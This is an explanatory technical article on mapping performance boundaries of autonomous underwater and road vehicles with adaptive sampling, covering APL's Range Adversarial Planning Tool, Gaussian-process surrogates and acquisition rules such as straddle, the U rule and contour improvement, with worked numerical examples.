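# Mapping Performance Boundaries of Autonomous Systems with Adaptive Sampling

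## What is a performance boundary, and why look for one?

An autonomous vehicle, such as an unmanned submarine or a driverless car, chooses its own actions based on sensor data. Engineers mostly learn how it will behave by running its software in simulation thousands or even millions of times. They then test a handful of cases on a live range. Boundary testing concentrates the simulation runs where a small change in the surroundings produces a large change in the vehicle's performance.

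Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), give an example in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*. In two simulated missions, an underwater vehicle must get past obstacles to a waypoint on limited fuel. The missions differ only in the position of one pentagonal obstacle, which is at 0.80 in the first and 0.79 in the second, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the limits set by the tester. The vehicle collides in the first mission. In the second, it has slightly more room and avoids the collision, but it never reaches the waypoint, because its software estimates that the way round the large obstacle is too long for the remaining fuel and turns the vehicle towards a recovery point.

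On an axis two kilometres long, that step of 0.01 would be 20 metres. Neither mission succeeded, so the boundary between them separates two kinds of failure, one much worse than the other.

### The terms, on one small mission

Mullins (2018), the lead developer of APL's search algorithms, defined these ideas exactly in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* and illustrated them with a mission small enough to draw. A vehicle leaves a launch point, travels to a goal, and then goes to a recovery point. One pentagonal obstacle stands somewhere in the area.

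The *system under test* is the autonomy software together with its simulated or real vehicle. Testers treat it as a black box. They set up a run, let it finish and look at what the vehicle did, without inspecting the software's internal reasoning. A *scenario* is one test setting, with a value for every parameter the tester varies. Here the tester varies only the obstacle's two coordinates, so a scenario is a pair of numbers. The *testing space*, which APL's papers often call the state space, is the set of all scenarios that the chosen parameters and their ranges allow, in this case a rectangle. The launch point and the goal stay fixed, so searching this rectangle can't show what would happen if they moved.

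A *score* is a number or label that the tester computes from a finished run. This mission has two yes-or-no scores, one for the goal and one for the recovery point. A *performance mode* is a class of outcomes that the tester treats as one kind of performance, and the two scores together give four of them.

| Performance mode | Reached the goal? | Reached the recovery point? |
|---|---|---|
| Total success | Yes | Yes |
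| Mission success only | Yes | No |
| Safety success only | No | Yes |
| Total failure | No | No |

The system under test can be written as a function *F* that turns a scenario *x* into a list of scores, *y* = *F*(*x*). Every possible list of scores belongs to exactly one mode, so every finished run does too. If the tester colours each point of the rectangle by its mode, the colours form patches, and the edges between patches are the boundaries.

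A *performance boundary* is a place in the testing space where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in performance. Mullins defines "small" with a fixed distance *D*. The boundary region between modes *a* and *b* contains every scenario of mode *a* that has a scenario of mode *b* within *D* of it, and vice versa. A finite number of runs cannot trace the whole region, but it can yield *boundary pairs*. A boundary pair is two scenarios in different modes, less than *D* apart, each the other's nearest neighbour in the opposite mode. Mullins's drawing of the small mission marks two such pairs, one between total success and safety success only, and one between total failure and safety success only. The 0.80/0.79 example shows the second kind of change.

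Somebody has to choose *D*. If it is too small, the search returns almost no pairs until the runs are very dense, but if it is too large, paired runs may differ in so many ways that comparing them explains nothing.

The jumps come from decisions inside the software. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) simulates a slightly larger mission, with three square obstacles, 400 metres on a side, in an operating area 2 kilometres across. Each obstacle can move east or north, so six numbers define a scenario. The software estimates the total distance left to travel, and if the battery can't cover it, the vehicle turns for the recovery point at once. As an obstacle moves sideways, the detour grows smoothly and the vehicle still completes its mission, until the estimate exceeds the battery's limit and the vehicle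 heads for the recovery point instead.

APL deliberately chose this naive rule so that there would be boundaries to find. The example explains what a boundary is, but it is poor evidence of how common sharp boundaries are in software built to perform well. Mullins asserts that the performance of autonomous vehicles is inherently discontinuous across the testing space. That seems plausible for software full of thresholds, though random currents and sensor errors can blur the boundaries.

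### Why runs are scarce

With two parameters, a simple grid is enough. A grid with 100 values per parameter has 10,000 scenarios, and if each run takes an hour, 100 machines can run them all in about four days. With six parameters, a grid this fine has a trillion scenarios, which would take 1,000 machines more than 100,000 years.

A single run can take more than an hour. Mullins notes that a simulated mission may last several hours, and that some autonomy software cannot run faster than real time, or needs several linked machines to run at all. When chance affects the outcome, testers also have to repeat each scenario, which multiplies the total simulation time.

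Live tests are scarcer still. Mullins and colleagues wrote in 2017 that US military ranges could carry out only a very limited number of them, while the systems arriving for test grew more complex. Experts usually designed short scenarios by hand, each meant to exercise one behaviour. Mullins saw that these scenarios tend to miss what happens when several objectives compete, and that testers' wish to challenge the vehicle conflicts with their wish not to lose it. Range capacity remains a concern. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, has called for more open-air range space, partly because of unmanned systems.

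The obvious way to allocate a limited number of simulation runs is a *space-filling design*, in which the tester spreads the runs evenly over the testing space in advance. One common type is the Latin hypercube, which for *N* runs cuts every axis into *N* equal slices and places one run in each slice. Another is the Sobol sequence, which places points by a fixed rule that leaves no large gaps. These designs have the advantage of assuming nothing about the system, but they don't adapt to results. If the first thousand runs show that the system succeeds throughout half the rectangle, half the remaining runs will still go there.

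The alternative is *adaptive sampling*, in which the results of earlier runs determine which scenarios to run next. This usually relies on a *surrogate model*, a statistical model that takes little compute to run. The search fits it to finished runs and uses it to predict the scores of scenarios not yet run. The surrogate links obstacle positions directly to scores, which is a much smaller problem than reproducing the software's reasoning, and a tester can work on it without access to proprietary code.

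APL built its Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) on this idea. RAPT searches adaptively for boundaries and returns boundary pairs from which test engineers can choose live tests. The Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center sponsored the tool. The center's job is to provide experimentation and testing capabilities for weapon systems, according to its *Accelerating Capability Delivery to the Warfighter Through Experimentation and Test*. Test engineers at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center's division in Keyport, Washington, helped APL define a realistic mission for a medium-sized underwater vehicle. APL installed the tool at Keyport and later tried some of its scenarios in the water there.

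### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Simulation can answer several questions about a vehicle, and a set of runs that suits one of them may be useless for another.

The simplest aim is to find any failure, which engineers call falsification. The tester states a safety rule, such as a minimum distance from obstacles, and searches for a case that breaks it. A cost function usually guides the search. If the cost is the vehicle's closest approach to an obstacle, the search keeps adjusting the scenario to reduce that distance until the vehicle breaks the rule. One counterexample proves that the system can fail. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) also describes a more demanding version, in which the aim is to find the most probable failure.

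Estimating how often the system fails is a different task, which requires a probability for each disturbance the vehicle might meet. The answer is the total probability of the cases that end in failure. Corso and colleagues single this task out as important for acceptance and certification. Failures of a mature system are rare, so ordinary sampling takes too long. In 2018 O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues pointed out that validating a self-driving car's safety on real roads would take billions of miles of driving. They instead used simulation with importance sampling, which makes rare events more frequent in the simulator and then corrects the estimate for the change.

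Boundary mapping aims to find where the outcome changes. The survey by Corso and colleagues does not include it among its tasks, which are falsification, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Mapping needs neither probabilities nor a single cost function that ranks every scenario from safe to dangerous. Mullins regards not needing a cost function as its main advantage, because such functions are hard to design and must be redesigned for each vehicle and mission. He adds that falsification methods stop at one failure and then only refine it. This criticism is fair to the basic method but less so to the field, since Corso and colleagues describe cost functions with an extra term that rewards exploring new areas of the search space.

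The underwater example shows how the three aims differ. Someone who only wants to find a failure can stop once the vehicle has collided with the obstacle at 0.80. Someone mapping the boundary also needs the run at 0.79, and then the rest of the edge. Estimating a failure rate requires knowing how often an obstacle will be in such a place in the waters where the vehicle will work, which neither run shows. Confusing these aims leads to wrong estimates. For example, a search that concentrates its runs near the edge of a failure region may see the vehicle fail in half of them, but that fraction doesn't measure the failure rate in service.

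The extra runs let the mapper compare the two scenarios in a pair. Because the scenarios are nearly the same, the small difference between them points to the cause of the change in performance, which helps engineers looking for a bug. Boundary scenarios are also the most likely to have a different outcome after a software update, so Mullins recommends them for checking a new version against an old one.

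### Is a test with a certain outcome worth running?

APL argues for finding performance boundaries on the grounds that a test should provide new information. Mullins and colleagues argued in 2019 that field tests are too expensive to run when the vehicle's performance is already certain. Mullins says the same of scenarios in which the system will almost surely succeed or almost surely fail. He extends the argument to the old habit of testing under the worst conditions, because a vehicle's behaviour may change somewhere in the middle of the range, which worst-case tests don't cover.

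In information theory, a run yields one bit of information on average if the tester thinks success and failure are equally likely, as on the boundary. If the tester is 99 per cent sure of success, a run yields about 0.08 bits on average, so it would take about a dozen such runs to provide as much information as one run on the boundary.

The weak point is the 99 per cent figure. In a simulation study, it comes from neighbouring runs that all ended the same way, which is decent evidence about the simulator. For a live test, it comes from the simulator, and one reason to hold live tests is that simulators are wrong in ways nobody has noticed. A live run in the middle of a supposedly safe patch checks whether that patch exists in the real world.

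The calculation also gives every surprise equal weight. A failure on a routine transit that the vehicle will make every week is worse than a failure among three awkwardly placed obstacles. The officials who accept a vehicle may need to see it do its ordinary work even if they learn little from watching. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists boundary testing among its methods for test planning, but also advises that testers should be able to create scenarios covering normal operations as well as unexpected events and emergencies. It warns that with black-box software, performance is unknown wherever nobody has tested.

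So the argument is strong as a rule for choosing simulation runs but much weaker as a rule for choosing live tests, which is where Mullins and colleagues applied it. Even in simulation, RAPT departs from the rule by also running tests in thinly sampled parts of the testing space, in case there is a boundary there that no earlier run has come near.

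## How does an adaptive search choose the next simulation?

An adaptive search has to split its runs between refining the boundaries that earlier runs came near and exploring regions that no run has sampled. It balances the two with an *acquisition function*, a formula that rates how useful each candidate run would be. RAPT uses its own formulas, but the standard ones come from *level-set estimation*, which uses few evaluations to find where an unknown function lies above or below a threshold *h*. For an underwater vehicle, the function might be its closest distance to an obstacle, and *h* the smallest distance the tester will accept.

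### The loop

Nearly every search of this kind repeats the same steps.

1. The tester starts with a small space-filling design, so that there are some scores to learn from.
2. The search fits the surrogate model, which gives each scenario a predicted score and a measure of how far off the prediction may be.
3. The search draws up a large set of candidate scenarios and works out the acquisition function for each. This needs only the surrogate, not the simulator.
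4. The simulator runs the candidate with the best rating, or a batch of candidates if several machines are free.
5. The search adds the new scores to the old ones, refits the surrogate and chooses again, until the budget runs out or a stopping rule applies.

Nobody has a firm rule for the size of the initial design. In *Sequential design of computer experiments for the estimation of a probability of failure* (2010), Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of ten runs per parameter, which would mean 20 runs for a mission with one movable obstacle and 60 for a mission with three. They call the question largely open, and they used five runs per parameter in one of their tests.

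Choosing a run must also take less time than running it. In *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005) used an adaptive search to find which values of seven cosmological parameters fit measurements of the microwave background. Choosing among 2,000 random candidates took 20 seconds, and simulating the chosen one took about three minutes. For a mission that takes an hour to simulate, 20 seconds would hardly matter. They drew new candidates in every round because a narrow region can lie between the points of a fixed grid and never be sampled.

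### Gaussian processes

In computer experiments the surrogate is almost always a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which the scores at any finite set of scenarios are jointly normal. For each scenario *x* it gives a prediction μ(*x*) and a standard deviation σ(*x*). The tester chooses a formula, called the *kernel*, that sets how strongly the scores of two scenarios are correlated, given the distance between them.

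In a simple example, the search varies one parameter, an obstacle's position between 0 and 1. Before any runs, the model has mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 1 everywhere, and scores at positions a distance *d* apart have correlation exp(−50*d*²). The first run, at 0.50, scores 1. At 0.40, the correlation with that run is 0.61, so the prediction rises to 0.61 and σ falls to √(1 − 0.61²), or about 0.80. At 0.20, the correlation is only 0.01, so the prediction and σ barely change.

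After *n* runs, the prediction at *x* is a weighted sum of the runs' scores, μ(*x*) = Σ λᵢ*y*ᵢ. The weights λᵢ solve *n* linear equations built from the kernel *k*, and the variance is σ²(*x*) = *k*(*x*, *x*) − Σ λᵢ*k*(*x*, *x*ᵢ). If chance affects the scores, the equations include a noise term.

The kernel contains the model's assumptions about how the score varies. *Design of Computer Experiments for Optimization, Estimation of Function Contours, and Related Objectives* (Bingham, Ranjan and Welch, 2016) uses a common family of kernels in which the correlation between the scores of two scenarios, *x* and *x*′, is exp(−Σ θⱼ|*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ|^*p*ⱼ), summed over the parameters. A large θⱼ means that the score changes quickly as parameter *j* changes. The exponent *p*ⱼ lies between 1 and 2, and higher values mean smoother functions. Software usually estimates θⱼ and *p*ⱼ from the runs and then treats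 them as known, so σ leaves out the uncertainty about the kernel. Because the formula depends only on the differences between the two scenarios' parameters, this kernel also assumes that the score is equally changeable in every part of the testing space.

Once the kernel is fixed, σ depends on where the runs were and not on their scores, so a search can choose a whole batch before seeing any of its results. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (2013), by Gotovos, Casati and colleagues, picks one candidate, shrinks σ around it as if the run had finished, and picks the next, updating the predictions only when the whole batch is done. In the paper's tests, batches of 30 chosen this way did only slightly worse than single runs. Taking the 30 highest-rated candidates did much worse, because they clustered in a few places. Because σ doesn't depend on scores, two neighbouring runs with opposite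 outcomes leave it just as small as two that agree, which is a problem at a cliff.

### The straddle rule and the U rule

Bryan and colleagues looked for a rule that would find where a function crosses a threshold without mapping the whole function. One candidate is to run the scenario whose side of the threshold is least certain, as measured by entropy. This finds one part of the boundary and then keeps sampling near it. Another is to run the scenario with the largest σ. This doesn't get stuck in one area, but it uses runs on scenarios far above or below the threshold and at the edges of the testing space.

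Their *straddle* rule combines the two concerns:

straddle(*x*) = 1.96σ(*x*) − |μ(*x*) − *h*|

The model gives a 95 per cent interval of μ ± 1.96σ. If the interval contains *h*, the straddle value is positive and equals the distance from *h* to the nearer end. The search runs the candidate with the highest straddle value. The comparison below shows the average number of runs each rule needed before the model put 99 per cent of test points on the correct side of the threshold (95 per cent for the function with four inputs).

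| Rule | Smooth function, 2 inputs | Discontinuous function, 2 inputs | Smooth function, 4 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 617 | 7,727 | 6,254 |
| Greatest entropy | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 6,121 |
| Greatest σ | 207 | 4,306 | 2,320 |
| Probability of wrong side × σ | 113 | 740 | 1,362 |
| Straddle | 106 | 963 | 1,265 |

Engineers who estimate the reliability of structures arrived at a different rule. Echard, Gayton and Lemaire (2011) combined a Gaussian process with a large fixed sample of candidate scenarios, drawn from the distribution expected in use. Their method, AK-MCS, next runs the candidate with the smallest value of

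U(*x*) = |μ(*x*) − *h*| / σ(*x*)

U is the number of standard deviations between the prediction and the threshold. Under the model, the true score lies on the other side of *h* from the prediction with probability Φ(−U), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The search stops when the smallest U in the sample reaches 2, so this probability is at most 2.3 per cent for every candidate.

The rules can disagree about which run to do next. Here are three candidates, with *h* = 0.

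| Candidate | μ | σ | Straddle | U | Probability of wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 34% |
| B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 31% |
| C | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 1.67 | 5% |

Straddle ranks them A, C, B, and U ranks them A, B, C. A leads under both rules because it is both close to the threshold and uncertain. The rules disagree over B and C because U is a ratio, while straddle is a difference measured in units of the score. Dividing μ and σ by ten would leave U unchanged, so U ignores how small both values are at B, where the model already places the score within about 0.25 of the threshold. C's interval runs from −0.26 to 3.26, which is far wider than B's and reaches further past zero, so straddle ranks C above B even though C's prediction is probably on the correct side. In practice, a search using U tends to finish a stretch of boundary before moving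 on, while one using straddle moves sooner to places with few runs.

Entropy rises and falls with the probability of being on the wrong side, so it ranks candidates exactly as U does. Yet Bryan and colleagues found that entropy often failed to converge, while Bect and colleagues found that Echard's U rule worked well on a standard reliability problem. The set-up probably explains the difference. Echard's rule chooses from a fixed list, and in a simulator without noise, σ drops to zero wherever a run has finished, so the search soon exhausts the doubtful candidates in one place and has to move. Bryan and colleagues drew new candidates every round and allowed for a little noise, so there was always another doubtful point next to the last one. Anyone using the U rule should probably use a fixed list too.

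### Contour improvement

Pritam Ranjan and colleagues had proposed another rule in 2008, for a simulator of queues in a computer network. It defines the improvement from a run with score *y* as

I(*x*) = ε² − min{(*y* − *h*)², ε²}, with ε = 1.96σ(*x*)

The value of I is ε² for a run that lands exactly on the threshold and zero for a run that misses by more than ε. Since *y* is unknown before the run, the search averages I over the model's normal distribution for *y* and runs the candidate with the highest average. Bect and colleagues found a mistake in the first published formula for this average, and Bingham and colleagues print a correct version.

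The later chapter applies the rule to a simulator of the Colima volcano in Mexico. The inputs were the flow's volume and the ground's friction, and the boundary of interest consisted of the inputs for which the flow would be one metre deep at one critical location. After 32 initial runs, the rule placed the next run close to the predicted boundary, in a corner of the input space where σ was large.

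For the three candidates above, the averages are 1.15 for C, 0.70 for A and 0.03 for B, which is a third ranking. C ranks first because the improvement is in squared units, which gives a large σ more weight. Barron Bichon and colleagues used a version without the squares, which gives 0.56 for A, 0.47 for C and 0.11 for B, the same order as straddle. Whether the rule uses squares therefore determines whether the next run explores or refines. Tests haven't settled which version is better. When Bect and colleagues compared them, the squared one did best on the reliability problem and the unsquared one did best on random functions. They concluded that tuning the rule was not easy.

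### Looking one run ahead

Straddle, U and contour improvement each score a candidate using only the model's prediction at that candidate. But a simulation also changes the predictions for nearby scenarios, so simulating an uncertain scenario in the middle of a large uncertain region is more useful than simulating an isolated one with the same μ and σ.

The method of Bect and colleagues, *stepwise uncertainty reduction*, takes this into account. For each candidate, the search takes a spread of scores that the run might produce (12 in their experiments). It updates the model as if each score had come back, adds up the probability of being on the wrong side over the whole testing space, and averages the totals, weighted by how likely each score is. It then runs the candidate with the lowest average, because that run is expected to leave the least doubt. The table of candidates isn't enough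 to rank A, B and C by this rule, because the ranking depends on what surrounds them.

An adaptive search chooses each run as though it were the last. In principle it could plan all its remaining runs together, but beyond a few steps there are too many possible futures to compute. Even looking one run ahead, a search with 30,000 candidates would need about 11 billion predictions to choose each new run. Bect and colleagues kept only the 500 candidates most likely to be on the wrong side of the predicted boundary, which cuts the number to 3 million with almost no loss of accuracy.

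The reliability problem had two inputs, four ways to fail and a failure probability of about 0.4 per cent. Bect and colleagues began with 10 runs and counted how many more runs each rule needed before its estimate of the failure probability settled close to the value from simulating all 30,000 sample points.

| Rule | Further runs to within 10% | Further runs to within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise uncertainty reduction | 16.1 | 36.0 |
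| Contour improvement, best setting | 17.0 | 36.8 |
| U rule | 21.0 | 36.4 |

So 46 runs could replace 30,000. Looking ahead helped while the estimate was still rough, but by the end the rules performed about equally well. Because looking ahead takes extra computing, it is most worthwhile when each simulation is very slow and the budget is a few dozen runs. These rankings are for estimating a probability, and Bect and colleagues warn that they could differ for another aim. Their method also weights the testing space by how often each scenario would occur. Someone who only wanted to find the boundary could weight all scenarios equally.

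### The LSE algorithm and its guarantee

The straddle rule was introduced without a proof that it would find the threshold, but Gotovos and colleagues supplied one for a similar algorithm, which they called LSE. LSE works on a finite set of *N* scenarios and keeps an interval for each. At step *t* it computes μ(*x*) ± √β*t* σ(*x*), where β*t* scales the width, and keeps only the part that overlaps with all the earlier intervals for that scenario, so the intervals never grow.

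The tester also picks a tolerance ε, in units of the score. If the bottom of a scenario's interval is above *h* − ε, the algorithm classifies the scenario as above the threshold. If the top is no higher than *h* + ε, it classifies the scenario as below. Otherwise the scenario stays open. Classifications are final. The algorithm next simulates the open scenario with the greatest *ambiguity*, the distance from *h* to the nearer end of the interval, and it stops when no scenario is open. If √β*t* is fixed at 1.96 and earlier intervals are ignored, ambiguity equals the straddle value.

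With √β*t* set to 1.96 and ε to 0.2, B's interval runs from −0.15 to 0.25. Its lower end is above −0.2, so the algorithm classifies B as above the threshold without running it. A and C remain unclassified. B's true score still has a 31 per cent chance of being below zero, but it is unlikely to be far below, and the tester has said that errors of less than 0.2 don't matter. The U rule has no such tolerance and would run B before C.

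The theorem says how wide the intervals must be and how long the search can last. Choose an acceptable probability of error δ and set

β*t* = 2 ln(*N*π²*t*² / 6δ)

Then the algorithm stops after at most *T* runs, where *T* is the smallest whole number satisfying

*T* / (β*T* γ*T*) ≥ C₁ / 4ε², with C₁ = 8 / ln(1 + 1/*s*²)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the noise, and γ*T* is the most information that any *T* runs could give about the function. With probability at least 1 − δ, every scenario ends up correctly classified for some threshold within ε of *h*.

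The proof has three parts. First, the intervals are wide enough that, with probability 1 − δ, all of them contain the true scores at every step. Second, each run yields some information and the total available is limited, so the greatest ambiguity falls roughly as √(βₜγₜ/*t*). Third, the algorithm classifies a scenario once its ambiguity falls to ε. Halving ε therefore takes somewhat more than four times as many runs, because β and γ grow slowly. For a very smooth kernel and *d* parameters, the condition becomes *T*/(ln *T*)^(*d*+2) ≥ *C*/ε² for some constant *C*, so the bound loosens quickly as *d* increases. *Truncated Variance Reduction* (Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, 2016) later strengthened the result and extended it to searches that can use more resources to make a run less noisy.

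The theorem is of limited use to a tester partly because its tolerance applies to the score and not to the scenario. A small ε locates the boundary precisely where the score crosses *h* steeply, but where the score is almost flat, the estimated boundary could be far from the true one and still meet the guarantee. For example, if the score changes by only 0.1 across the whole axis, an error of 0.02 in the score corresponds to a fifth of the axis.

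The guarantee also requires wider intervals than those used in the experiments. With 10,000 scenarios and δ at 5 per cent, √β*t* is 5.0 at the first run and 6.6 at the hundredth. Gotovos and colleagues considered the bound conservative and used 3, so the version they tested explores less than the version with the guarantee. The difference can change which candidate the search chooses. Of the three candidates, A comes first at 3, but C overtakes it at any value above 3.25.

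The tests used response times from 1,568 internet servers and chlorophyll levels in Lake Zurich. On both, LSE and straddle performed about equally well, and clearly better than running the scenario with the greatest σ. I think this is decent support for the simple straddle rule, and that the theorem roughly explains why it works.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem assumes that the function is a random draw from a Gaussian process whose kernel the tester knows. It also assumes that the noise is normally distributed, independent from run to run and of known size. A tester of new autonomy software knows none of this at the start.

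Many of the published tests use functions that fit the assumption well. In the lake experiment, the function being searched was drawn from a Gaussian process fitted to the measurements, and the kernel came from a second set of lake data. Bect and colleagues ran some of their comparisons on random functions generated with the same kernel that the search then used. These tests compare rules fairly, but they don't show what happens when the kernel is wrong.

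Bingham and colleagues give an example of σ being wrong on a smooth problem. To find the best place for a tidal turbine in the Bay of Fundy, they fitted a Gaussian process to 20 initial simulator runs. At the next location, the model predicted 123.5 megawatts with a standard deviation of 5.7, but the simulator returned 159.7, more than six standard deviations higher. The first 20 runs had all fallen where the power changed gently, so the fitted kernel was too smooth for the peak. Adding the new run partly corrected the model and raised σ in other parts of the map as well.

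That was a search for a maximum, where a surprise of this kind is welcome. A boundary search can rule out a region before running any simulations there if σ is too small.

### Why a cliff is harder

An abrupt change from success to failure makes the problem worse. In the earlier example, with its single obstacle position and kernel exp(−50*d*²), success now scores 1, failure scores −1, and *h* = 0. If the vehicle succeeds at 0.49 and fails at 0.51, a smooth curve through both points has to drop steeply between them and can't level off immediately on either side. At 0.40 the model predicts a score of 6.1, with a σ of 0.5, although no run can score more than 1.

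If the vehicle succeeds at 0.40, the prediction has the right sign and the error is harmless. But the model would give the same numbers if there were a pocket of failures at 0.40. U is 12 at that point and straddle is about −5, so both rules would choose to simulate elsewhere. If both earlier runs had scored 1, σ at 0.40 would still be 0.5, because σ doesn't depend on the scores.

Refitting the kernel helps, since a function that changes faster now fits the data better. But the new kernel applies to the whole testing space, so it also raises σ where the score is smooth, and the search runs unnecessary simulations there. The model's σ can end up too low near the cliff or too high everywhere else.

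Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, point to a more basic difficulty. If a score jumps from −1 to 1, no scenario scores exactly 0, so the level set the model is meant to trace may be empty even though the region of success has a definite edge.

The results of Bryan and colleagues are some evidence that the rules can still work on a discontinuous function. Straddle needed 963 runs there, which is a lot for two parameters and nine times as many as it needed on the smooth function with two inputs. But random choice needed over twelve times as many, so straddle's advantage over it grew. Their kernel may have helped, because it assumed much less smoothness than the one in the example above. I expect straddle to remain a sensible way to choose runs near a discontinuity, but I wouldn't rely on the theorem or the model's uncertainty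 estimates there.

### Weakening the assumptions

Researchers have been relaxing these requirements one at a time. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed β, which controls the width of the intervals, with a random draw from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. Testers no longer have to choose β by hand, and the method keeps a theoretical guarantee without widening the intervals as the search goes on. For the three candidates, the draw would be large enough to put C first about once in 200 rounds. The method still needs a suitable kernel.

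To handle cases where the kernel is wrong, Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) proposed a rule that picks simulations to enlarge the region known to be above the threshold, with an extra term that favors points with high variance. They prove that the rule keeps exploring however badly the kernel fits. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't cover the few thousand simulations that a tester might be able to run.

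In *AK-MCS-C2*, Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot instead correct the uncertainty estimates by adding conformal prediction to Echard's method. Conformal methods measure the model's prediction errors on runs left out of the fit, then use those errors to set the width of the intervals. The resulting guarantee doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed. However, such guarantees usually hold on average over scenarios, so they are less reassuring about a small region where no simulation has been run.

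The kernels described so far also need a distance between scenarios, but some parameters, such as the type of sonar, have no natural distance between their values. Shahrokhian, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Design for Contour Estimation from Computer Experiments*, extend adaptive boundary search to simulators that take both numerical and categorical inputs. *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* (2026) handles large numbers of parameters by using one acquisition function for the whole space and another inside small regions near the threshold.

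To handle the cliff, Betti and colleagues label each run as above or below the threshold instead of predicting its score. They then fit a support vector machine, a classifier that places a dividing surface as far as possible from the labelled points on either side. Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, had already used a classifier for a car approaching a traffic jam, but with runs chosen in advance. Betti and colleagues choose runs adaptively, by generating many candidates along the current dividing surface and running a well-spread batch of them.

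On functions and simulators with jumps, this method generally found the boundary with fewer runs than the Gaussian-process rules. But a label doesn't record the size of the score. A vehicle that clears an obstacle by a centimetre gets the same label as one that clears it by a kilometre, so the classifier can't use a shrinking margin as a sign that a boundary is near. The method also assumes that a scenario gives the same result every time, and Betti and colleagues leave noisy simulators to later work.

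## How does the Range Adversarial Planning Tool search for boundaries?

RAPT searches for places where the scores change sharply, at any level, without using a threshold *h*. These are the cliffs that cause trouble for level-set estimation. Mullins developed two acquisition functions for this search. One uses a Gaussian process. The other uses only the nearest finished runs, and it did better in APL's tests.

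### The parts of the tool

RAPT searches for boundaries automatically once the tester gives it two files. The testing-space file lists the parameters of the environment, the mission and the vehicle, with a range for each one that varies. The score file contains the rules for judging a finished run.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Parser | Turns the two files into settings for the search |
| Adaptive search | Chooses a batch of scenarios, with every parameter rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
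| Scenario generator | Converts each scenario into files that the simulator can read |
| Job scheduler | Sends the files to a computing cluster, starts the simulations and collects the results |
| Simulator | Takes the autonomy software through each mission |
| Scoring component | Computes the scores and returns them to the search |
| Boundary identification | After the last run, groups the runs into performance modes, pairs neighbours across each boundary and ranks scenarios by their distance from one |

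The search receives only scores from the simulator, so an engineer can change the vehicle or the mission without rewriting the search. APL wrote its own underwater simulator and autonomy software for its studies. The 2017 version of RAPT also had an interface based on the Test and Training Enabling Architecture, a standard for linking test ranges and simulations, so testers could connect other simulators.

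RAPT is no longer used only on underwater vehicles. In an interview with Uncrewed Systems Technology (2023), a trade magazine, Cara LaPointe of the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy said it was already in use. Testers had applied it to surface vessels to check whether they complied with collision regulations. Her institute had also paid for a graphical interface that shows engineers where a software change has improved performance and where it hasn't.

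### Where the threshold went

The score file arranges the scores as a tree. The bottom level holds measurements, such as the vehicle's closest distance to a waypoint. A rule, usually a threshold, turns each measurement into a yes or no, and rules higher up combine these results. For example, mission success might require the vehicle to reach every waypoint and finish every survey, while safety success might require it to avoid all obstacles and reach the recovery point.

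RAPT's search doesn't need a preset threshold, but the tester still has to decide what counts as success and build any threshold into the scores. Suppose a vehicle must stay at least 20 metres from obstacles, and its closest distance falls steadily from 30 metres to 10 as an obstacle moves. If the score is the distance itself, its slope is the same at 20 metres as anywhere else, so RAPT has no particular reason to run scenarios there. If the score is a yes or no for whether the vehicle stayed far enough away, it jumps at 20 metres, and the search can find the jump.

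RAPT also doesn't use the cost function that usually guides falsification, so users don't have to decide how bad a missed waypoint is compared with a collision. It only checks whether nearby outcomes differ, which makes it easy to use several scores at once. However, when outcomes are labelled, RAPT gives a change from total success to total failure no more weight than a change between two kinds of failure.

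Mullins and colleagues noted in 2019 that adding scores makes the search more likely to find every boundary but also dilutes it, because the same budget has to cover more kinds of change. They advised searching on a few scores near the top of the tree and keeping the detailed measurements for later analysis.

### Slope times uncertainty

The Gaussian-process version rates a candidate scenario *x* by

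*M*(*x*) = |∇μ(*x*)|^*g* · σ(*x*)^*v*

Here ∇μ is the gradient of the predicted score, so |∇μ| measures how steeply the prediction changes around *x*. σ is still the model's standard deviation, which grows with distance from the finished runs. The tester chooses the exponents *g* and *v*. If *g* is 0, the search uses only σ, and the runs spread out evenly over the testing space. If *v* is 0, the search keeps going back to the steepest slope it has found.

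This formula multiplies two quantities, whereas the straddle rule subtracts one from another, so a scenario gets a high rating only if the predicted slope is steep and few runs are near it.

The formula can give a scenario a high rating even when nothing suggests a boundary there. Suppose there is one parameter, the kernel is exp(−50*d*²) from the previous section, and *g* = *v* = 1. The vehicle succeeds at 0.40, which scores 1, and fails at 0.60, which scores 0. The midpoint at 0.50 has a slope of 7.0 and a σ of 0.59, so its rating is 4.2. The scenario at 0.30, on the far side of the success, has a slope of 6.1 and a σ of 0.79, so its rating is 4.9 and the search would try it before the midpoint.

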